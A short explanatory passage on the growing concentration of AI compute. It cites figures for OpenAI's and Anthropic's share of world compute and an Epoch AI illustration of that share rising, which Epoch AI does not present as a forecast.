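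The use of chips may become concentrated too. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share rises from 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within five years because their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and the shortage of memory and power makes such growth harder to sustain.
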